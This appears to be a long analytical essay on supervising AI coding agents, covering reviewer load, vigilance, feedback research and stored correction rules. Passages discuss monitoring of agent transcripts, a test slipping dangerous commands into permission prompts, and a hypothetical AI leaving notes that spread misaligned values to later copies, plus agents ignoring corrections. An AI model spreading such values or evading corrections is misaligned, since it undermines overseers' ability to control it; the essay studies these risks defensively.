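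The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

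So people at this company had a fairly fixed amount of time for writing corrections, and most of the extra work received none. In the example above, that would add a lot of supervision time, because an unchecked session takes almost three times as much of it as a checked one. But He and colleagues found no sign of such damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes.

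The example may set L too high for this company, or automated reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for. The measures are also coarse and miss defects that nobody had found by April 2026. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower harm. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may have found the change harder to absorb.

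Careful review did not get faster either. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests with written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall delays fell mainly because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

Other evidence suggests that the shortage of review time is widespread. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the median developer spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, and 56% said that keeping up had become harder since AI-written code arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half since early 2024. Among people who run many agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed by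 another person fell from about 50% to below 30%.

AI companies themselves cannot have people check every session. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. The flag rate implies a total of at least 50 million transcripts a week. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 200,000 full-time reviewers.

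### Where the model breaks down

The model has a fixed list of ten error types, but agents make new types of error as they take on new tasks. With r = 0.9, each new type adds about 22 minutes before a correction removes it, which is easily manageable if one appears every ten sessions. Without checking, the same error would add 12 minutes to every session until somebody noticed it. New types are therefore a reason to keep some checking even after every old correction has held.

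Some errors also do more harm than others. A misspelled name and a deleted database should not have the same value of L, and a supervisor would sensibly spend more time checking for the deletion. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of a long task, likewise counts only time. It suggests that a fuller version include money, emotional costs and risk.

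The model treats errors as independent, but one error often causes others. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using an AI model to annotate them. The original fault typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, and the visible symptom appeared much later. A supervisor who sees only the end result may correct the symptom, and the underlying fault can then produce a different symptom next time. In that case, the model's r would be low even if the system remembered the correction perfectly.

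The assumption of a constant d may be the most misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The share of defects they found varied widely between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. (A supervisor's d can also change over time, as trust or fatigue sets in.)

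The average can therefore be 0.8 even if the supervisor never catches one type of error. For that type, rd is zero and the expected number of occurrences has no limit, because nobody gives the correction that would remove it. If one of the ten types in the example were like this, it would account for 20 hours over 100 sessions, nearly as many as checking and the other nine types combined.

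## How repetition and forgetting change the risk

The supervisor's chance of catching an error, d in the model above, may fall as the same mistake recurs. Someone who has explained the same thing many times may get tired, approve work out of habit, or fix errors without telling anyone, and then miss something serious. There is good evidence for parts of this explanation, but nobody seems to have followed supervisors through repeated corrections of one mistake to see whether their checking got worse.

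### Approval by habit

The clearest measurements concern permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks whether it may run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. That rate could be reasonable, since most of the commands are probably safe. To find out how closely people read the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

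An error occurs 1/(rd) times on average before a correction removes it, so a drop in d from 17% to 5% would more than triple the average number of occurrences. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic was using the study to support replacing the prompts with auto mode, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 17% is already very low, so tiredness can explain only a small part of the misses.

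The decline resembles much older findings. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer on a dial for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Research has also found that people respond less to an alarm that has usually been false. These results apply better to long runs of harmless prompts than to repeated correction, because a recurring mistake keeps giving the supervisor a good reason to look.

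Outside the laboratory, people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble.

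That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people simply pay less attention over time. Still, many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. When Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The number of interruptions also doesn't capture the errors that nobody interrupted. And people who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the tool from early on, so some of the difference may come from who keeps using it.

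### What rested reviewers miss

People miss many errors even before they have had time to get tired. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser under human supervision. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and each session lasted one hour.

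They first watched people supervise several tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, much as Nyechiel's agent had guessed names. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

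The researchers then tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, and two-thirds of the answers were wrong. Participants recognised the wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The comparison is rough because each type of summary was tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

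For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record of the agent's actions and compared this with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With so few participants, these estimates are very uncertain.

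Errors were common in all three studies and no participant had spent weeks repeating the task, so neither the rarity of errors nor boredom can explain the results. The rise in confidence is itself a problem, because a supervisor who feels sure of an answer has little reason to keep checking it.

### Shortcuts and silent fixes

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw AI agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits and wrote instructions in advance, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. One reason may be that they mostly gave it small tasks.

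Asking for a fix gave developers more to review, because they felt they had to read all the code again in case the agent had changed something elsewhere. To save time, many skimmed, and some treated a good plan as proof that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar work, and one developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

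Trusting the plan is the riskiest of these shortcuts, since Tang and colleagues found that agents often break instructions they have clearly received. But the developers linked their shortcuts to the volume of code and the need to move fast, not to repeatedly correcting the same mistake. The interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

People sometimes notice a problem and let it go. In the first of the Magentic-UI studies, one participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway, and another noticed that it had found only five of six recipes and thought that was good enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this within an hour of people first using the tool, so it can happen without repeated failures. Silent fixes are probably common too, given how much agent-written code the developers in SWE-chat deleted. In the survey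 *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), 48 of 62 respondents said that a model's failure to help did not affect their motivation, while others felt frustrated or gave up. But the question was about failure in general, and people may well feel differently when the same kind of failure keeps happening.

Over a longer period, supervisors may also lose the skill they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at the work itself and become worse at judging it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. They also warn of a feedback loop, because companies train models on human feedback and careless approvals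 could reinforce bad work. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Repeated correction might slow the loss of skill a little, since it makes the supervisor think.

### Familiar errors and rare ones

When an agent forgets its corrections, its repeated mistakes are annoying but easier to anticipate. After two wrong names, Nyechiel knew exactly what to check in the next brief. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that having a sense of what the agent usually gets wrong helped them decide how to guide it. Several participants in the Magentic-UI studies expected to develop the same sense with more time.

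If corrections hold, the remaining errors become rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for target objects. When half the images contained a target, people missed about 7% of the targets, but when only 1% did, they missed about 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Supervisors should still miss fewer errors in total when errors are rarer. At those rates, people would miss 3.5 targets in 100 images when targets are common and only 0.3 when they are rare. Removing errors still reduces the total harm, unless the remaining errors are about twelve times as harmful as the average error was before. They could easily be that harmful if corrections remove misspelled names and leave the occasional deleted database. It is unclear whether the effect is as strong when people review an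 agent's work. Anthropic's testers faced a rare danger, but the study did not vary how rare it was.

### When an update moves the errors

An update can also make a supervisor's knowledge of the system obsolete. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a game. Online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing.

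Accepting everything earned nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern, so a worker who had learned, for example, that it was wrong only about blue squares could accept everything else and average 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Scores improved unless the update introduced new kinds of error, in which case workers scored lower than they would have with no update until they learned the new pattern. Suppose that none of the remaining errors involve blue squares. A worker who still distrusts only blue squares will accept advice on the other 80% of objects, which consist of the 65% of all objects where Marvin is right and the 15% where it is wrong. The worker then earns an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, so almost all the earnings disappear even though the AI has improved.

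Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, with the lowest from a model predicting deaths in hospital. Penalizing new errors during training improved compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

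These results are from 2019 and concern small classifiers and an artificial task. Later work supports parts of the argument. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), Mohanty, Lim and Luther switched people between an older and a newer face recognition model without telling them, and found that such changes were hard to notice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants carried their expectations of an AI from one task into the next, so experience with one kind of work can mislead a supervisor about another. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes the same drop and recovery after updates, but its source is Bansal's research. None of these works repeats the 2019 experiment with a language-model agent.

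A stored correction is a small update of this kind. For example, a rule against guessing names might lead an agent to leave out names it could have looked up. Its supervisor, who has learned to check for wrong names, would then have to start checking for missing ones.

### The case for forgetting

Forgetting has safety benefits. If a supervisor gives a bad instruction, or an attacker hides one in a web page, it disappears when the session ends unless something saves it. Each new session also starts with the model the company tested. Investigators can rerun a failure from the same starting point without reconstructing months of accumulated memory.

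Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this situation will not last. Like Patel, Herd thinks a worker who cannot learn on the job is of limited use, so companies have a strong economic reason to add memory. But an agent that keeps its conclusions can change its alignment, meaning how well its goals and values match what people intended. Suppose a model has learned to be helpful and harmless to people, and then concludes and remembers that some AIs count as people. It would then apply the same stated values very differently.

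Useful learning and dangerous learning use the same mechanism. Herd would like to block only beliefs that change an agent's values, but he thinks it would be hard to separate them from the beliefs that make it good at its job. His evidence is weak. It is mostly anecdotes, which he had not tried to reproduce, about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware or made radical statements in long conversations. He proposed testing the idea by giving simple agents memory in text-based environments and watching how their beliefs change.

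Readers disagreed about how bad this would be. A commenter called plex thought memory was one of the main reasons most current alignment work would fail on future systems. Herd replied that the work probably left a gap but would remain useful, because these agents would still have a language model at their core. The writer Gwern looked into the memory OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT and saw no large effect. This suggests that memory in early 2025 was too limited to test Herd's argument properly. Today's products retain considerably more.

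Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers a hypothetical AI that only occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. On one of those occasions, it writes a note urging later copies to care about this treatment. Copies that read the note may write more like it. Goals that involve influencing the future are especially likely to spread because they give the AI a reason to pass them on. If the AI has a one in 1,000 chance of writing such a note in each session, the chance of at least one note after 1,000 sessions is 63%. Without memory, the risk in each new session stays at one in 1,000.

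Tests before release could easily miss this, since the attitude is rare at that point and testers cannot simulate a long history of notes building on one another. Testing is harder still when a model's weights keep changing. The proposed countermeasures partly restore forgetting. Developers could delete memories periodically, keep several separate memory stores, run some copies without memory, or use a copy without the agent's memories to monitor its actions. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example.

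Forgetting also protects less than it seems to. Redwood counts shared code and workplace chat as possible long-term memory, so an agent with its memory switched off may still read what an earlier session left in a project. A model that never changes keeps the behaviour its developer tested, but also any flaws the tests missed.

### When one recurrence is too many

For most mistakes, what matters is the average. If an agent keeps using em dashes, the supervisor loses a few minutes each time. But if it deletes a customer database, the first uncaught occurrence may do permanent damage. For a mistake with probability p per session, the chance of at least one uncaught occurrence in n sessions is

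1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If the AI makes the mistake in 1% of sessions (p = 0.01) and the supervisor catches 80% of those mistakes (d = 0.8), the chance that at least one goes uncaught over 100 sessions is about 18%. If the supervisor catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the chance rises to 58%. With auto mode's catch rate of 89%, it would still be about 10%.

Adding a person to the automatic check may not help much. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That could work better than the experiment suggests if such reviews are infrequent and deliberate. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, although they surely reject some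 plans because of taste rather than because they detect danger.

Requiring human approval only for actions that cannot be undone would greatly reduce the number of approval requests. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the check has to come before the agent makes a payment, sends a message or changes a record. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described how the system recorded or monitored its actions. Only 6 clearly described where someone or something could stop an action, and 2 described how to recover from a mistake. The systems may have controls that these documents leave out, but a supervisor who relies on the documents would often not know whether an action can be stopped in time.

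A second breach of a safety limit is also strong evidence that the correction did not work, whether the agent forgot it or ignored it. Repeating the correction leaves the same risk for the next session. If Nyechiel's agent marks a task as done after being told never to, the safer response is to take away its permission to mark tasks as done.

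## What research on feedback and mentoring shows

Psychologists have spent about a century measuring how feedback affects people's work. Feedback helps on average, but a large share of it makes people perform worse.

### Feedback that lowers performance

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, collected 607 comparisons of performance with and without feedback, covering 23,663 observations. They expressed each result as an effect size,

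d = (average score with feedback − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores.

The average effect size (d) was 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received feedback did better than about 66% of people who received none. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback lowered performance. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this.

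Kluger and DeNisi argue that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs a person's attention. *Feedback in medical education*, a workshop report, describes the three levels in their theory. At the lowest level, people think about how to do the task, including which strategy to try. At the middle level, they think about effort, and work harder if they have fallen short of a standard. At the top level, they think about themselves, including whether it is worth carrying on and whether to believe the person giving the feedback. Feedback should help most when it keeps attention on the task. For example, telling a new assistant who gets names wrong to look them up in the directory keeps attention on the task, whereas calling them careless makes them wonder whether they are any good at the job and doesn't help them get the names right.

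*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) reproduces some of the comparisons that Kluger and DeNisi used to test the theory. These comparisons draw on 470 of the effects, which average 0.38.

| Feature of the feedback or task | Average d with it | Average d without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Praises the work | 0.09 | 0.34 |
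| Discourages the learner | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Concerns a very complex task | 0.03 | 0.55 |

(Hattie and Timperley label the second row as feedback on correct and incorrect answers, but Kluger and DeNisi were comparing feedback that included the solution with feedback that did not.)

Praise, discouragement and threats to self-esteem all draw attention to the person, and all are associated with weak or negative effects, as the theory predicts. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because the studies that used praise may have differed from the others in other ways. On very complex tasks (last row), feedback made almost no difference on average, which is a reason not to assume that people learn easily from being corrected.

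### How much the feedback explains

Hattie and Timperley combined 12 earlier meta-analyses of feedback in classrooms. The average effect size was 0.79, about twice the 0.40 that Hattie had calculated for schooling in general. The studies with the largest effects gave students information about a task and how to do it better.

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, went back to the original studies and got a lower figure. They pooled 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, or 0.48 without 35 extreme results, some of which came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward that listed effects above 10. They also counted each study only once, but they attributed most of the difference from the earlier figure to excluding studies that lacked usable data or did not measure learning in an educational setting.

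The average of 0.48 may be too high. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42, compared with 0.63 for studies that only tested students before and after feedback, where some students might have improved anyway. Effects were also larger in journal articles than in dissertations, probably because disappointing results are harder to publish. The average for controlled studies is very close to Kluger and DeNisi's, so about 0.4 seems a sensible estimate. Only 17% of the effects were negative, possibly because this analysis left out settings outside education, such as workplaces.

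The average combines kinds of feedback with very different effects. Rewards and punishments had an effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which told students whether they were right and what the answer was, had an effect of 0.46. What Wisniewski and colleagues call high-information feedback, which also helps students see why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time, had an effect of 0.99. That figure relies on only 42 effects, and the researchers sorted the studies by reading their abstracts, so its exact size is doubtful. But the order of the three makes sense and agrees with the earlier work.

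A supervisor also can't tell from an effect size whether a lesson will carry over to the next case. Hattie and Timperley distinguish feedback about the task, about the process behind it, about how learners monitor their own work, and about the learner as a person. They consider feedback about the person the least effective. Feedback about the task is the most common kind, and it often fails to generalise. They cite a 1998 study by Thompson in which students improved on the questions they had received feedback on but did not use it to answer others. An agent does much the same when it learns the right name for one email handle and then guesses the next. Feedback about the process, such as "look it up before you write it down", should apply to more cases.

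But longer explanations do not always help. In a 1985 experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues, which Hattie and Timperley also describe, students read passages and answered multiple-choice questions. Students given only the correct answer did better afterwards than those who were also told why the other options were wrong. The experimenters suspected that discussing the wrong answers had made them easier to remember. This result seems to conflict with the figure of 0.99. Perhaps people can learn a fact from the right answer alone but also need the reason to learn a way of working, though neither study tested this.

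### Help that decreases as the learner improves

Good teachers also adjust how much they help. In 1976, the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor taught 30 children aged three to five to build a pyramid out of interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone. She spent much of her effort with the three-year-olds keeping them interested. The four-year-olds mostly needed her to point out mistakes, and the five-year-olds often wanted only confirmation that they had got it right. Wood, Bruner and Ross called this help scaffolding. The tutor handles the parts of a task that are beyond the learner, who can then concentrate on the rest.

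Wood and colleagues compared children of different ages and had no group that learned in another way, so their study cannot show that reducing help improves learning. A small experiment that Wood published with other colleagues in 1978 came closer to showing this. Young children learned a similar building task best from a tutor who gave more help after each failure and less after each success.

Medical training follows the same principle. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed organising it around tasks that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee, which he called entrustable professional activities. In the scheme that grew from this, trainees first watch, then do the work with a supervisor in the room, then with one within easy reach, then alone, and eventually they supervise others. Supervisors judge each activity separately, so a junior doctor may take blood alone but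 still need someone present when putting in a chest drain.

Tara Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2008 that supervisors in teaching hospitals consider more than skill when they decide how closely to watch a trainee. They also judge whether the trainee is conscientious, tells the truth about what they have done, and knows the limits of their ability. A less skilled trainee who asks for help at the right moment may need less watching than a better one who never asks. The study describes how supervisors make these decisions, but not whether they make them well.

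### What mentoring costs the mentor

A mentor gives up time now so that a newcomer makes fewer mistakes later. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) measured both what mentors give up and what newcomers gain at a large American online retailer. The figures here come from the June 2026 revision of their working paper.

Software engineers at this company must have colleagues review their code before it goes live. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. In 2020 the offices closed and everyone worked from home. If sitting together had been causing extra feedback, the difference in feedback between the teams should have shrunk then.

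While the offices were open, engineers on teams that sat together received 23.9% more comments on each program (a single set of changes to the code). Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed, and the main estimate is that sitting together increases feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per program. Comments from people outside the team did not change in this way, so it is unlikely that the teams sitting together simply had work that needed more discussion. About half of the effect came from follow-up exchanges. Engineers who sat near their teammates asked more questions about the comments they received, even though the reviews took place online.

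The newest and youngest engineers gained the most feedback from sitting with their team, which fits the pattern of heavy supervision early on. Their code also improved after the company started requiring three office days a week. Newer engineers on teams based in one place were 2.7 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, meaning a change that someone had to undo completely and at once. Among all engineers on those teams, the difference was 1.4 points. Only 3.5% of programs have such bugs, so these are large improvements.

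The benefits also seem to last. During the closure, when everyone received similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had sat with their team were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those who had not. Their code was better the more months they had spent on such a team. Emanuel and colleagues have no measure of code quality from before the closure, so they cannot rule out that these engineers were better to begin with. But whether a team sat together often depended on whether a desk was free nearby when a new person joined, which makes the comparison more believable.

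Mentoring took time from experienced engineers' own work. While the offices were open, those who sat with their team wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main codebase than those on split teams. This is a considerable loss, since the typical engineer wrote about two a month. The gap disappeared when the offices closed, and a similar one appeared after people returned. Some of the lost time may have gone on ordinary conversation rather than mentoring. When the researchers presented the results at the company, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She thought she got more done when working from home, but feared this was only because she was helping her colleagues less.

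The company also lost some of the return on its senior engineers' time to other employers. During the closure, 1.2% of the engineers who had sat with their team left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the first group and about a sixth of the second had left.

### Learners who forget the correction

All of this assumes a learner who can remember being corrected. Some people with amnesia cannot, which makes them the closest human parallel to an AI system that starts every session afresh. In 1994, the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson taught words to 16 people with amnesia. All of them learned better when the experimenters prevented them from making mistakes than when they learned by trial and error. Therapists quickly adopted this method, called errorless learning, to help people with memory problems.

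Page, Wilson and colleagues, in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, used a similar task in two later experiments. In the first, 23 people with lasting memory impairments learned two sets of 12 words. For one set, the experimenter gave a hint such as "I am thinking of a five-letter word beginning with WA", let the person guess three times, and then gave the answer. For the other set, the experimenter gave the answer immediately. Each person wrote down the correct words and went through each set three times. When the experimenters later gave only the first two letters, people with severe and with moderate impairments both did better on the words they had never had to guess.

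Baddeley and Wilson's explanation relies on the difference between explicit and implicit memory. Explicit memory is conscious recollection, such as remembering that "water" was a wrong guess. Implicit memory affects what comes to mind without any recollection of why. After a person has said "water" and heard that it was wrong, the word will come to mind more easily next time. Someone with a healthy memory also remembers the correction and rejects the word, but a person with severe amnesia does not, so having made the mistake makes them more likely to repeat it.

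Other researchers thought the advantage came from whatever explicit memory the patients had left. Hunkin and colleagues (1998) found that errorless learning helped when people tried to recall a word from its first two letters, but not when they completed a fragment such as "– – T – S –", which was meant to test implicit memory. Page and colleagues object that the fragment test could not have detected the effect. If the answer is "artist" and the person had wrongly guessed "arches", "arches" does not fit the fragment and so cannot compete with the right answer. They also argue that guessing would not harm a person whose explicit memory was good enough to tell the answer from the wrong guesses.

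Their results support this view. People in both groups were good at recognising the words they had learned, unless the alternatives included their own earlier mistakes. The severely impaired group had almost no memory of where a word had come from. They remembered the material from the training but not which parts of it were wrong.

Mistakes can help people with ordinary memories learn. Kornell, Hays and Bjork reported in 2009 that people remembered an answer better when they first guessed wrongly and then learned the right one than when they spent the same time studying it. Errors become a problem, however, when the correction does not last as long as the error.

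### Where the comparison holds

Unlike the people in these experiments, an AI agent with fixed weights loses its mistake along with the correction when the session ends, so it is no more likely to repeat the mistake than before. It becomes more like them if something from the session is saved. Suppose an agent puts the wrong name in a brief and the supervisor corrects it in conversation, but the uncorrected draft stays in a folder. In a later session, the agent may read the draft and copy the name. A memory built from old conversations could do the same harm if it kept the agent's statements without recording which ones the supervisor had rejected.

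If a learner, whether a person or an AI system, will not remember a correction, it is better to arrange the task so that the mistake cannot happen, for example by having software fill in names from the directory.

Explaining a correction to an AI agent, like mentoring a person, takes time now to save time later. In the model above, each type of error takes up an average of 3.2 minutes per session. If a full explanation takes 15 minutes longer than a bare correction but stops the error for good, which the bare correction would not, the supervisor recovers the extra time after about five sessions. If the agent loses the explanation when the session ends, the supervisor will probably never recover that time, so a sensible supervisor will give short corrections or fix the work without comment. Research on people suggests that these habits are wrong for a system that can retain what it is told,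 so supervisors may have to start explaining more when they switch to one.

Withdrawing supervision on the basis of evidence also makes sense for both trainees and AI agents. Ten Cate's principle of trusting a trainee with one activity at a time suits AI agents because an agent that summarises email reliably may still be bad at deleting it. The qualities Kennedy and colleagues identified also matter for agents. In the clinical audits described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 needed less human review than GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence better indicated when it was wrong. A supervisor who cannot rely on an agent's reports of its progress has the same reason to keep checking as one whose trainee lies about having examined a patient.

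Evidence of competence may go out of date sooner for an agent than for a doctor. A doctor who has shown that they can put in a chest drain is still the same doctor next month, but an agent may be running on a different model by then, and its supervisor would have to collect some of the evidence again.

### Motivation, copying and judgement

The comparison between people and AI agents is weakest where feedback works through motivation or self-image. Kluger and DeNisi attribute the harm feedback can do largely to people thinking about themselves instead of the task, getting discouraged or losing trust in their critic. Tone may affect an AI agent within a session, since it is part of the text the model reads. But if nothing from that session survives, harsh words in it cannot discourage the agent in the next one. Corrections can still make an AI system worse, for instance by giving it incomplete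 advice. But the human studies do not predict how often that will happen, and the gain of 0.99 standard deviations that students made from fuller corrections is not a reason to expect the same gain in an agent's work.

An organisation can also copy a correction written for one AI agent to all its others with almost no extra effort, which it cannot do with people. The senior engineers at the retailer had to teach each newcomer separately, and when an engineer left, the company lost what that person had learned. If 20 supervisors have agents that make the same error, and one supervisor spends the extra 15 minutes on an explanation that works for all of them, the group recovers the time within a single round of sessions. A good explanation therefore helps far more than it would in ordinary mentoring, and a bad one does more harm, because either can reach every agent.

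People are also better placed to judge where a correction applies. A human assistant told never to guess a name from an email handle would probably realise that the same goes for a nickname in a chat app, but that they can still use a name the sender has signed at the bottom of the message. They know why the supervisor was annoyed, and they can ask if they are unsure, as the engineers who sat near their teammates did. A model that reads a stored correction later has to work out its scope from the wording, often without the conversation that led to it.

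This advantage has limits, as the students in Thompson's study failed to apply their feedback to new questions. A capable model may well do better when the note includes the reason for the correction. But if the note reads only "do not guess names", the model cannot determine whether the supervisor was worried about embarrassing mistakes, privacy, or one client who had complained.

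## Keeping corrections as written notes and rules

A note such as "do not guess names" can prevent a mistake only if a person or a program notices the correction, decides that it should last, and writes it down with its scope and exceptions. In a later session, the note has to reach the agent's context window, and the agent has to act on it. Ideally, something then checks the result. Any of these steps can fail, but many of the failures seem to happen after the agent already has the note.

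### From a remark to a rule

People often write the rules themselves. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, a Microsoft team describes how its engineers add a rule after a review comment if they think the same mistake could plausibly happen in another context. Even careful rules can need unforeseen exceptions. One of the team's rules required agents to release every object of a certain kind after use, while another prohibited them from releasing network clients that a shared component managed. The team noticed the contradiction during a code review and narrowed the first rule.

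Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, automates this work. A language model reads each message from the user and looks for corrections that could apply again. "Be detailed this time" affects only the current task, whereas "from now on, be more detailed" replaces a stored preference for short answers. Every rule must be based on the user's own words, and if a correction's scope stays unclear, the system creates no rule.

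Zhou and colleagues tested this step on 192 instructions, consisting of 24 requests each worded eight ways. The system rejected all 48 that applied to a single task and held back all 24 that left it unclear when the rule should apply. Of the 120 that should have lasted, it accepted 113, but only 105 kept their full meaning. So about one in eight lasting corrections was lost or distorted before any later session began. Real complaints, such as "You left debug files again", are probably harder to interpret than these controlled sentences.

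### Finding the right rules

The simplest way to use stored rules is to load all of them in every session. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* describes an alternative for coding projects, in which a rule lists the file paths it applies to and loads only when relevant. Memory systems such as Mem0 instead search their records for ones that resemble the current task.

Searching gets harder as the collection grows. With a library of 47 rules, TellOnce found 93.3% of the rules that applied to a task. With 497 rules, it found only 80.0%, so about one relevant rule in five would never reach the agent. The share of its selections that applied also fell, from 84.8% to 70.2%.

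### The gap between access and compliance

Zhou and colleagues' small test, whose violation rates appeared earlier, shows what happens when the rules do reach the agent. They collected 142 cases, all from about two months of one person's work, in which a coding agent had acted against a correction. They turned 19 into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files, and built the memory stores from the other 123. The task prompts did not mention the preferences under test. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

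| What the agent had | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No record of past corrections | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
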